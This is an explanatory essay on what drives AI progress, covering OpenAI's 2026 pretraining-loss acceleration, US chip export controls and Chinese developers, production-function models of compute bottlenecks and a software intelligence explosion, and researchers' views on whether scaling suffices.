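GPT-4o and o3 are almost equally good at predicting text, but o3 is far more capable. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a better base model than either, yet scored well below o3. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan calls loss (a measure of a model's error in predicting text) an excellent research tool but objects to using it alone to limit AI development, partly because it leaves out reinforcement learning.

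Open-weight models show a similar pattern. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov compared reasoning models built on base models that had the same perplexity but came out at different times. Their capability scores rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall (95% interval 35% to 75%). About half of the progress therefore came from something other than better text prediction. Ivanov doesn't know whether this holds for the leading closed models.

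### The break in 2026

Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the biological anchors report and now works at METR, analysed OpenAI's figures with Jean-Stanislas Denain and Tom Cunningham. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), they fitted two straight lines to the published scores, excluding an internal model's score. Log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.90 to 0.76 would have taken more than six years at the old rate, but takes less than one at the new rate.

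This doesn't mean that effective compute began growing seven times as fast. Nobody knows the lowest possible score on this text, and the closer a model gets to that floor, the more effective compute each further improvement takes. In the MIT experiments with small transformers, multiplying compute by ten removed about 19% of the avoidable loss. If the same held for OpenAI's models, going from 0.90 to 0.76 would require about 17 times the effective compute if the floor were 0.3, and nearly 900 times if it were 0.6.

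The philosopher Toby Ord is concerned that the shape of OpenAI's graph may be an artefact of how the company measured it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reports Ord's concern in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but thinks it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits it used little held-out data. He also mentions that, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI switched to a tokeniser (the program that cuts text into tokens) with a larger vocabulary. If the company did not correct for this, the scores before and after are not strictly comparable. A larger vocabulary makes tokens longer and so harder to predict. The switch could therefore have hidden some progress in 2024 and made the earlier trend look too flat, but it is less likely to explain a break two years later.

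The choice of text could matter more, because developers can improve a model's predictions of code by adding more code to its training data, without improving it equally at everything else. OpenAI chose code because that is the measurement it relies on most, but a graph for general text might show a smaller break. Ivanov's result for open-weight models did not depend on whether he used code or web text, which is mildly reassuring.

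It is also unclear why broader measures of capability do not show the same break as OpenAI's log-perplexity. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a research note in which METR researchers hypothesise that this is because models differ in how well they use additional output, such as written-out reasoning.

Pachocki attributes the 2026 acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute. He writes that automation played a smaller part, although AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models. The LessWrong user gw gives a compatible explanation in *gw's Shortform* (2026), writing that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining. Once it solved the problem in early 2026, according to gw, it could apply two years of accumulated research and use computing capacity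 that earlier models had left idle. If so, the acceleration came largely from delayed gains arriving at once, and the new rate may not last.

Mowshowitz's reading of the graph supports part of this account. He takes it to show that OpenAI's base models improved little between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 in late 2025, except for the larger GPT-4.5, so the company's progress in those years came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. Whatever prevented OpenAI from scaling up pretraining, the company seems to have overcome it partly with software that let it use hardware it already had.

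Pachocki expects AI to contribute more. He thinks many fundamental advances in pretraining could arrive as soon as 2027, as they did in mathematics, because researchers in the field have often missed simple ideas for years. If he is right, a shortage of ideas has been holding pretraining back, and AI could quickly relieve that shortage. But he concedes that deep learning depends more on experiments than mathematics does.

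### Reconciling the two accounts

METR credits most of Anthropic's current acceleration to AI assistance, while Pachocki credits most of OpenAI's to research and compute. But METR measured the performance of finished models, including the gains from post-training, and Pachocki measured base models. AI assistants could be speeding up post-training a great deal at both companies and pretraining less, since pretraining trials are larger and slower.

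OpenAI's phrase "compute investments" is also ambiguous, since the company may have trained larger models, run more experiments or both. Raschka would like to see the same graph with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. Without it, outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from larger training runs. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, who believes that a very large part of the recent acceleration comes from using compute more efficiently rather than using more of it.

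Even at Anthropic, progress may require training compute to keep growing. In the example above, software improves 45-fold a year and compute grows fivefold. If compute stopped growing, effective compute would grow 45-fold a year instead of 225-fold, and progress on a log scale would slow by 30%. Before the acceleration, the same change would have slowed it by 59%.

The damage would be greater if some software gains depend on scale, as the transformer's do, because a company whose training runs stopped growing would never get the rest of those gains. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks the effect is probably small in practice, because companies are likely to measure software progress every few months. Training runs grow little in that time, so their growth can explain little of the measured gain.

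Some commentators have extrapolated from Anthropic's data to predict nearly full automation of AI research by the end of 2027. They assume that nothing now in adequate supply will become scarce before then. The data can't establish this, because they cover only one year at a company whose chip supply was expanding.

### Chip export controls as a natural experiment

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Chinese developers have capable researchers and access to much of the same published work as American companies, so comparing the two is a natural experiment that gives some idea of what happens when hardware is scarce but software talent is not.

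DeepSeek-V3, the Chinese model from late 2024, is the best-documented case. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips that Nvidia designed to comply with the first export rules. The company's technical report gives the model's size and the amount of training data, which imply about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute. Meta had used 3.8 × 10²⁵, more than 11 times as much, for Llama 3.1 405B, its largest open-weight model at the time. In DeepSeek's tests, V3 beat Meta's model on most benchmarks and came close to the leading closed models.

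Several of DeepSeek's savings were responses to scarce or slow hardware. The model uses only about 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token. DeepSeek did most of the training calculations with 8-bit numbers, which take less memory and time than the usual 16-bit ones, and set aside part of every chip to manage traffic over the slow connections between chips. The shortage seems to have led its researchers to focus on efficiency, with considerable success.

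Even so, V3 doesn't show that an elevenfold shortage of compute hardly matters. It came out five months after Llama 3.1, and five months of software progress would account for a factor of 2.6 at Epoch AI's central estimate of 10× a year. Meta had also chosen a simpler design that uses all of its weights for each token, so its model was not the most efficient that American companies could build. DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million covers only the final run, and the earlier research and experiments may have used far more compute.

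DeepSeek's staff have named compute as a limit. In a 2024 interview with the Chinese business publication 36Kr, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that money had never been the company's problem and that the ban on advanced chips was. He also thought China was behind in software. He estimated that Chinese developers needed up to four times the compute of the best foreign ones for the same result, and attributed the gap equally to model design and training and to less efficient use of data. A year and a half later, DeepSeek acknowledged in its report on V3.2 that the model had less world knowledge than leading closed models because it was trained with less compute, and the company planned to use more.

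Epoch AI estimated at the start of 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. If effective compute at the frontier grows 15-fold a year, a seven-month lag means about a fivefold gap in effective compute. A Chinese company with a tenth of its American rivals' training compute could then stay only seven months behind if its software were twice as efficient as theirs, or if benchmarks overstated its models' abilities. This rough calculation shows how a large difference in hardware can produce a modest delay when the frontier is moving fast.

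The difference in hardware is large. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. At fivefold growth a year, making up that 14-fold gap would take about 20 months. The limit is the number and quality of chips that Chinese factories can produce, which more money can't quickly change. Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work. Power is not the obstacle, because China has plenty of electricity.

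### Distillation, rented chips and other complications

Comparing two data centres doesn't measure how much compute Chinese companies have. They stockpiled Nvidia chips before successive rules took effect, and some have obtained smuggled ones. They have also rented Nvidia chips in data centres outside China, which was legal for most of the period. The hardware shortage has therefore been milder than the domestic figures suggest, which makes the small lag in capability weaker evidence that software can replace chips.

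Distillation also distorts the comparison. A Chinese company that trains its model on an American model's answers benefits from compute that the American company paid for. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. Nobody outside these companies knows how much the data helped. But a developer that learns from frontier models may need much less compute than one that has to advance the frontier, so Chinese results are a poor guide to what would happen if every company faced the same restrictions.

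American companies have more revenue and can raise more money, so they would have part of their advantage in compute even without export controls. They can also spend more on training data and staff, so chips may not explain all of China's lag. China's domestic chips are also becoming more useful. TechNode reported in December 2026 that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash model. Running a finished model is easier than training one, but serving users on Huawei chips can free Nvidia chips for training or experiments.

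A tighter restriction may soon provide better evidence. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required companies to have licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, wherever those data centres are. Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all its overseas chips, according to unnamed sources cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026).

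Moonshot's expectation bears on the marginal question more directly than most of the evidence, because it concerns one company with the same researchers and fewer chips. If each release brings a similar improvement, losing the chips would halve the company's pace. But a company can respond to scarce chips by releasing smaller updates or concentrating on efficiency, so release dates are an imperfect measure of progress. American developers are also trying to stop distillation, so if Moonshot slows down, it may be hard to tell whether the cause was fewer chips or less access to answers from other companies' models.

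## Economic models of AI research with limited compute

If a company like Moonshot could no longer get more chips, it might try to compensate with extra research effort, either from people or from AI systems doing the same work. Economists study whether this could succeed using production functions, equations that relate an organisation's output to its inputs. AI companies publish too little data to settle the question, but the equations show which unknown quantities the answer depends on.

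### The most that extra researchers can add

The usual equation is

Y = (αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, K is experiment compute and L is research labour, each measured as a multiple of its level today. α is the weight on compute, and ρ describes how easily labour can replace it. Economists usually convert ρ into the elasticity of substitution, 1 / (1 − ρ), which is higher when one input can more easily replace the other. At an elasticity of 0, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels.

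Suppose that compute stays at 1 while labour grows without limit. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero, and the equation reduces to

Y = α^(1/ρ).

With α = 0.5 and ρ = −1, this gives 0.5^(−1) = 2, so even an infinite number of researchers could only double the pace. With ρ = −0.2, the limit is 0.5^(−5) = 32 times today's pace. There is no limit if the elasticity is 1 or more.

| Elasticity | ρ | Pace with 10× labour | Pace with 1,000× labour | Ceiling |
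|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2× |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 2.4× | 4.9× | 5.7× |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 2.8× | 10× | 32× |
| 1 | 0 | 3.2× | 32× | None |

The elasticity matters only modestly when labour grows tenfold, but a great deal when it grows a thousandfold, as it could with AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. If a day of expert research takes 500,000 tokens, that is equivalent to 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. Frontier companies now employ thousands. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's models.

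The ceiling also depends heavily on α, the weight on compute. Raising α from a half to two-thirds cuts the ceiling at ρ = −0.2 from 32× to about 8×. The ceiling limits the pace of progress but not how far software can improve. A company at 32× would make a year's progress in 11 days, but it would slow down as good ideas became harder to find.

### Estimates of the elasticity

Most estimates of ρ come from other industries. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson gives a range of −1.2 to −0.15, which would limit AI research to between just under 2 and about 100 times its present pace. Epoch AI has cited an elasticity of 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing, which would put the limit at about six times.

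Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity at AI companies using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff over this period. If a company responds by buying so much more compute that compute's share of its spending rises, it is treating the two as substitutes, and the elasticity is above 1. They estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which implies no ceiling.

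They then changed one assumption to allow for the possibility that researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest training runs. In that case, the input that matters is the number of such experiments a company can afford, not its total FLOP. Although the price of a single FLOP fell, training runs grew so fast that the cost of a frontier-sized experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, as they would if researchers couldn't do without them. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers would add nothing without extra experiments.

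The disagreement is therefore mostly about what an experiment has to be, and the same data fit both views. The data are also poor. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of frontier-sized experiments never changed, although that number is one of the inputs whose effect they wanted to measure. Their estimate of 2.58 also fell to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices differently, which is too close to the threshold of 1 to tell which side the true value is on.

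In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) describe these results as inconclusive, even though Whitfill and Wu belong to their group. They suggest that companies randomly assign amounts of labour and compute to research teams and compare their progress. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. OpenAI's survey asked a similar question about giving up compute or staff, but it didn't ask about losing both at once. Answers to that question would help show how well one can replace the other.

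### Returns to software research

A software intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI software ever faster without more hardware. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that one is possible if AI takes over AI research. Better software would let the same chips run more or better AI researchers, which would improve the software further. But new improvements usually become harder to find as the easier ones are made.

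Economists describe this contest with an equation for the rate at which software efficiency, A, improves:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is research effort, λ measures how strongly progress responds to effort, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research and compute for experiments is not a constraint, doubling efficiency, A, doubles E. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so it rises over time if λ is larger than β. The ratio λ/β is the return to software research, r. Each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last if r is above 1, and more time if r is below 1.

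Researchers estimate r by dividing the past growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. Ho and Whitfill (2025) did this for three subfields of AI in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Chan and colleagues report that the central estimates ranged from 1.2 to 1.9. But two of the three 90% intervals included values below 1, and one of those ran from 0.4 to 2.7.

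Chan and colleagues use averages from that work, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, to show how fast an explosion could be. Each doubling of efficiency would take 76% as long as the one before. If the first took four and a half months, progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half. But a λ of 1.40 means that twice as many researchers make 2.6 times as much progress, which is odd because people working in parallel tend to duplicate one another's work. Halving both λ and β would leave r unchanged but stretch the year and a half to more than two and a half years.

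Compute is the larger problem. If the elasticity is exactly 1, so there is no ceiling, and compute has a weight of two-thirds, research effort is K^(2/3) × L^(1/3). Doubling the number of AI researchers then raises research effort by only 26%. The one-third weight on researchers also divides r by three, so estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 become 0.4 to 0.6. Ho and Whitfill found that allowing for compute in this way took r below 1. Progress can therefore fade instead of exploding even when there is no ceiling.

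Treating AI labour as a single quantity also implies that enough first-year students could match the best researcher in the field. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of work it gets out of each chip on those tasks. An intelligence explosion needs both to improve fast enough. If AI only becomes more efficient, the tasks that still need humans limit the pace of research, and if it only takes on new tasks, the same chips have to cover more work.

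Tadepalli estimates a return of 3.45 for the range of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency, and both must exceed 1 for an explosion. The intervals are wide, and an explosion occurs in 49% of his simulations. He finds that knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty, more than knowing everything else in the model. His model includes the compute that runs AI researchers but not the compute for their experiments, so the 49% is best read as the chance of an explosion if experiments are not the bottleneck.

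### Davidson's case for a high ceiling

Davidson accepts that compute could eventually stop an explosion but doubts that it would do so early. In the Forethought note, he argues that estimates from manufacturing are a poor guide to AI research. They usually measure what happens within a year or so of a change, before firms have reorganised to make better use of their inputs. Over longer periods the elasticity tends to be closer to 1, and AI researchers might reorganise in weeks, while human firms may need years. The estimates also come from cases in which the ratio of labour to capital changed by a factor of about two, while an explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. Such a large extrapolation is a good reason to distrust high estimates of the elasticity as well as low ones.

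He also points out that manufacturing studies count workers, while AI researchers could become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. Eight AI researchers were asked what would happen if every colleague were as good as the best one, and their median guess was that progress would be six times faster. The sample is small, but the answers suggest that counting researchers leaves out much of the effect that better ones could have.

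Davidson's best argument is that K in the equation should stand for experiments instead of chips. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. Both inputs then grow during an explosion, and the two-thirds weight on compute no longer divides r by three. The obvious objection is that experiments have to be frontier-sized, so their number stays fixed however efficient the software becomes. Davidson answers, as he did to Josephson, that frontier-sized experiments have become scarcer over the past decade without slowing progress.

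That answer shows that researchers can do without some frontier-sized experiments, but it doesn't show how many. As those experiments became scarcer, companies hired many more researchers and bought far more compute for smaller trials. An explosion on fixed hardware would add researchers but not chips. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on this point mixed, because researchers can already extrapolate from very small runs in some cases, but small runs reveal little in others.

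Finally, Davidson finds the implied ceilings too low to believe. With unlimited brilliant researchers, a company could design better experiments, stop failed ones early and optimise every part of its code, so he thinks a ceiling below 10× is implausible and one below 30× doubtful. He therefore puts ρ between −0.2 and 0. This argument is weaker than the rest because it derives the elasticity from an intuition about the ceiling, which is the thing in dispute. He admits that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling.

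Davidson put the chance of a software intelligence explosion, despite compute bottlenecks, at 10–40%. He defined it as a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute in less than a year with no new hardware. If ρ lies in his range of −0.2 to 0, compute hardly limits progress until AI labour exceeds the human contribution by several orders of magnitude, so a company's progress could accelerate rapidly at first and still reach a limit later.

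### Software gains that need growing compute

Estimates of r come from years when training runs were growing quickly, so they may include scale-dependent gains, such as the transformer's in the MIT experiments, that would not continue if compute stopped growing. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that earlier analyses of a software intelligence explosion ignored this, but also used low estimates of software progress, which pushed their results in the opposite direction.

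Davidson's argument that the bias is small depends on how companies measure progress. Davidson imagines a company that trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. The 2025 software would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the newer model, so the company reports a gain of 3.3×. To measure the new software's gain without extra compute, the company should use it to train a model with 10²⁵ FLOP and compare that model with the old software. In the example, this gain is only 2.5×.

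Because r depends on the logarithm of the gain, correcting the gain from 3.3× to 2.5× lowers r by about a quarter, which would take an estimate of 1.2 down to 0.9. The correction would be smaller if companies measure every few months, as Davidson expects.

The MIT results, in which the transformer's saving grows with compute to the power 0.39, allow a rough test. Suppose each year brought one equally scale-dependent innovation, compute grew fivefold a year, and measured software progress was threefold a year. A company that compared models a year apart would overstate the yearly gain by a factor of 5^0.39, or 1.9, and r would be less than half the measured value. If it compared them every three months, the factor would be 1.17, and r would be only 14% below the measured value. Innovations as scale-dependent as the transformer are rare, so the true correction would probably be smaller still.

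Davidson's conclusion follows if his guess about company practice is right. But the published estimates of r come from models released over many years, not from quarterly measurements inside companies, so the larger correction may apply to them. Companies could settle this by publishing how well their new software performs at last year's scale, as Davidson asks.

Frequent measurement also can't show what researchers would discover if compute stayed fixed. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found so many scale-dependent methods because they expected larger machines and looked for ways to use them. If compute stopped growing, they might look instead for methods that improve small training runs. There may be many such methods left to find, since leading companies have had little reason to search for them, or there may be few.

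### Limits to parallel research

The standard growth model behind r assumes that doubling research effort speeds up progress by the same proportion, however large the effort already is. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, a report for Epoch AI, Trammell (2026) argues that this can't be right. However many engineers a robot factory adds, they will not double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, usually over several rounds.

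Some steps in AI research must also happen in order. Each step of a training run depends on the one before, and the design of one experiment often depends on the result of another. If every improvement took a week to test and built on the last one, a company would get 52 rounds a year whether it had a hundred researchers or a hundred million. If each round made training 5% more efficient, the yearly gain would be about 13×. Extra chips would let the company test more ideas in each round, but shortening the rounds would take faster chips or smaller experiments.

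The researchers also have to coordinate. Copies of one AI model can share code and results instantly, which should make them easier to organise than people. But they share biases, and a million copies may have many of the same ideas. Trammell therefore extends the standard model to include the technology for dividing up research and combining the results. At any moment, useful research effort is limited by whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for coordinating them.

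An estimate of r above 1 is then not enough to predict an explosion. If methods of coordination improve as fast as the supply of AI researchers grows, the standard result holds. If they improve more slowly than that but faster than the software, the explosion comes later. If they improve more slowly than the software, automation may give a faster but steady rate of progress with no explosion.

Nobody has measured which of these applies. Trammell proposes giving progressively larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, for a fixed time and seeing when extra agents stop helping. METR's agents in that contest found few further improvements after spending a few thousand dollars, but the reason may have been their limited ability rather than a limit on parallel work. Trammell still expects automation to speed up research greatly, and his argument is mainly about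 how long the acceleration could last.

### How strong the feedback loop is now

A feedback loop can exist even when AI does only part of the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether today's partial automation is already enough for AI progress to keep accelerating without more compute or staff. They multiply three quantities: the return to research, the increase in research effort from a more capable model, and the increase in capability from more efficient software. Acceleration sustains itself if the product is greater than 1.

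They set the return to research at 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have both grown about threefold a year. Epoch AI's capability index gives a value of about 6.5 for the effect of software on capability. The remaining quantity must therefore exceed 1 / 6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each additional point on the index has to raise research productivity by more than about 15%.

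The actual figure seems to be lower. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when AI did little or nothing to speed up engineers. Its staff have since reported a fourfold gain in their own productivity, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high.

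The threshold is at least as uncertain as the 9%. Epoch AI's central estimate is that software progress is 10× a year. If that is right and research inputs still grow threefold a year, the return to research is 2.1 instead of 1. The threshold then falls to about 7%, below the 9%, so the loop would already sustain itself. But research inputs may be growing faster than threefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had risen 100-fold in six months. Counting that compute as research effort would lower the return and raise the threshold.

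The 9% figure also depends on research productivity rising as much as staff productivity, although research needs compute as well. If labour has a weight of one-third, making staff four times as productive makes research only 1.6 times as productive, which is a gain of about 3% per point. That is a fifth of the original threshold and less than half of the lower one.

Naam (2026), a futurist and novelist, similarly concludes in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He expects very rapid progress by the standards of other technologies but argues that each further gain takes exponentially more resources, so companies may need better AI just to keep up their current pace. He also wrote that there was no sign of runaway acceleration. Less than two months later, METR published its finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly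 doubled in speed. This weakens his claim about acceleration but does not refute the rest of his case, because a loop too weak to sustain itself can still speed up progress as long as people keep adding chips and staff.

Even a self-sustaining loop might improve only part of the software. Cunningham and colleagues give an example in which training consists of two processes, and AI can improve only one. If the two cost the same at first, making one ten times cheaper reduces the total cost by a factor of 1.8, and making it free reduces it by a factor of 2. They expect limited spurts of progress like this, most likely in work that a computer can check cheaply. AI could also become much better at improving algorithms while most other economically useful abilities lag behind.

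The amount of code staff merge is one measure of AI's contribution that doesn't rely on their own sense of how productive they are. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per person each day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, infers from this that AI has more than doubled what a typical Anthropic researcher gets done. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, AI helps only with coding, and the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work is 1, their total output rises to 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times its earlier level.

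The gain in total output barely changes with the elasticity, because researchers move their time to wherever it is most useful. At an elasticity of 0.5, researchers would spend less time coding, so AI would have to make them 23 times faster at it to explain the eightfold rise, and their total output would be 2.7 times higher. At an elasticity of 2, they would spend more time coding, so a fivefold speed-up would be enough, and total output would be 2.9 times higher.

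The inference is much more sensitive to the value of the extra code. In a METR trial from early 2025, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's programmers now write 1.8 times as many lines for the same task, the estimated gain drops from 2.8× to 2.1×. Programmers also use AI to write code they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand. Some of Kwa's colleagues think he relies too heavily on a single statistic.

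Kwa's figure is for researchers, and the gain for research as a whole is smaller. If labour has a weight of 55% and compute doesn't change, 2.8 times the labour speeds up research 1.8-fold. That is close to METR's guess about AI's contribution at Anthropic, although the 55% weight is also a guess. Over the same 16 index points, the speedup averages less than 4% a point, so a large effect on research today is compatible with Naam's scepticism about an explosion. However, the average may understate the current strength of the feedback loop, because merged code per person was only 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025, and most of the rise to eight times came in the next six months.

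## What current systems still lack, and whether scaling can supply it

A feedback loop of this kind speeds up the sort of progress AI companies already make. That may not be enough to reach human-level AI if today's systems lack something essential that nobody yet knows how to build. Several prominent researchers think something essential is missing. If they are right, the lack of a new idea is what limits progress, and more compute would help mainly by letting people search for that idea faster. They disagree about what is missing, and some make much stronger claims than others.

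### Researchers who think an idea is missing

Yann LeCun, who left his post as Meta's chief AI scientist in November 2025, takes the strongest position. He told Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, that language models are useful but will certainly not lead to human-level intelligence. He says they succeed because language is easy compared with the physical world (Fortune, 2026). He thinks they lack a world model, an internal means of predicting how an action will change the world. In a talk at Brown University (2026), he argued that a system with a good world model could plan by comparing the likely results of several actions before choosing one.

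LeCun's alternative is a design called JEPA. Language models predict the next word and video generators predict every pixel, but JEPA predicts a compressed summary of what comes next and ignores details that don't matter. The news site Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes a robot that used Meta's version of JEPA to move objects on command, although it had never seen them before. LeCun's evidence against language models, reported in The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, is that there are still no domestic robots, no cars that can drive themselves anywhere in any conditions, and no machines that can match a ten-year-old or even a house cat.

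A language model that controlled robots well on unfamiliar tasks would be evidence against his view, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 partly does this. It scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, up from 27.6% for the previous version, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. It also beat most of the systems built specifically to control robots. In Anthropic's demonstrations, which Zvi Mowshowitz describes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, it used real robots to solve a puzzle cube and unscrew a bottle cap. These are short tasks in tidy settings, and a household robot would have to cope with far more. Still, the results weaken the claim that a model built largely on text can't learn much about physical action.

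Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the start-up SSI, thinks the problem is how models learn. He told Patel, in *Ilya Sutskever*, that 2012 to 2020 was an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, when companies could reliably improve results by adding data and compute to the same recipe. He doubts that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, so he expects a return to research, "just with big computers".

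Sutskever thinks the most fundamental gap is that models generalise much worse than people. He compares them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. A classmate who does well after 100 hours will probably have the better career. Companies train their models like the first student, often with exercises inspired by the benchmarks they hope the models will do well on. This could explain why a model can pass very hard tests yet introduce a new bug in a program while fixing another.

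Sutskever also argues that discovering ideas takes less compute than people assume. AlexNet, the image classifier that started the deep-learning boom in 2012, used two graphics chips, and no single experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64. Patel objected that the transformer became standard only after people tested it at larger and larger scales. He added that, by public estimates, OpenAI spends $5–6 billion a year on experiments, while SSI has raised $3 billion in total. Sutskever replied that large companies divide their compute among many projects and that SSI has enough to prove its ideas, though he accepts that more compute helps build the best possible system. The MIT experiments partly support him, since the transformer's advantage appeared at a scale a university could afford.

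His prediction about scale is testable in principle. If the largest training runs keep growing fivefold a year, they will be a hundred times larger by about late 2028, three years after the interview. He would be wrong if a model trained at that scale with 2025 methods learned new skills as easily as a person does. But no developer will leave its methods unchanged for three years, so a clean test will probably never happen.

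Models can already learn some new rules from very little experience. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out, and Mowshowitz reports that Fable 5.2 scored 79% on it with the standard supporting software and 97.7% with Anthropic's own. However, the experience doesn't change the models' weights, so unless they keep notes, they have to work out the same game again the next time they play it.

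Continual learning would remove that limitation by letting a model keep learning after its developer has finished training it. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs* (Kantrowitz, 2026), Hassabis lists it among the abilities still missing, along with better memory, more efficient use of the text a model can consider at once, and better long-term planning. He thinks AGI will probably need one or two more big breakthroughs, but he isn't sure, and he says there is still plenty to gain from existing methods. Unlike LeCun, he is certain that large models like today's will be a key component of AGI. He regards Google's video generator as a step towards a world model.

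Hassabis would be wrong about the need for a breakthrough if an agent could do a job for months and steadily improve using only longer memory and written notes. The evidence so far is mixed. According to Hindustan Times, Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 copies of itself for eight days and produced a working operating system from an empty folder, which would require some ability to plan. Yet Andon Labs, which tests models by having them run a simulated vending-machine business, found that the same model struggled with memory. Memory now looks like a more serious gap than planning, at least outside programming.

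Hassabis also sets a very high bar for AGI. It would need every cognitive ability that any human has shown, including Einstein's ability to come up with general relativity, as well as physical skill. In January 2026 he thought this was five to ten years away. Someone could accept everything he says about missing breakthroughs and still expect scaling to produce AI that can do ordinary office work.

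OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a weaker claim in a 2026 talk, betting that researchers could find an architecture that improves on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on the LSTM. He advised them to use AI to look for it. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, quoted the talk in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling* and took it as a concession that scaling will not produce AGI. But Altman was talking about how large a gain was possible, not claiming that AGI requires it. The MIT group extrapolated that moving from LSTMs to transformers cut the compute needed at the largest scales by a factor of thousands. Another gain of that size would bring human-level AI closer even if the transformer could eventually have got there with far more compute. Altman's bet would look bad if researchers spent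 years searching with AI's help and found no architecture whose performance improved faster with added compute than the transformer's.

Marcus thinks scaling alone will never make language models reliable. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he argues that much of the recent improvement probably came from combining models with conventional software, such as code interpreters and programs that check answers, and not from making the models larger. The ARC-AGI-3 score rose from 79% to 97.7% with different supporting software, which suggests that such additions can matter a lot. A larger model that became highly reliable at open-ended work without those tools would be evidence against him. But no leading company now relies on scaling alone, so AI could keep improving rapidly by other means even if he is right.

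All of these people have a financial stake in whether scaling is enough. LeCun and Sutskever have between them raised billions of dollars for companies that depend on a better approach than scaling today's models, while Google and OpenAI are spending far more on data centres.

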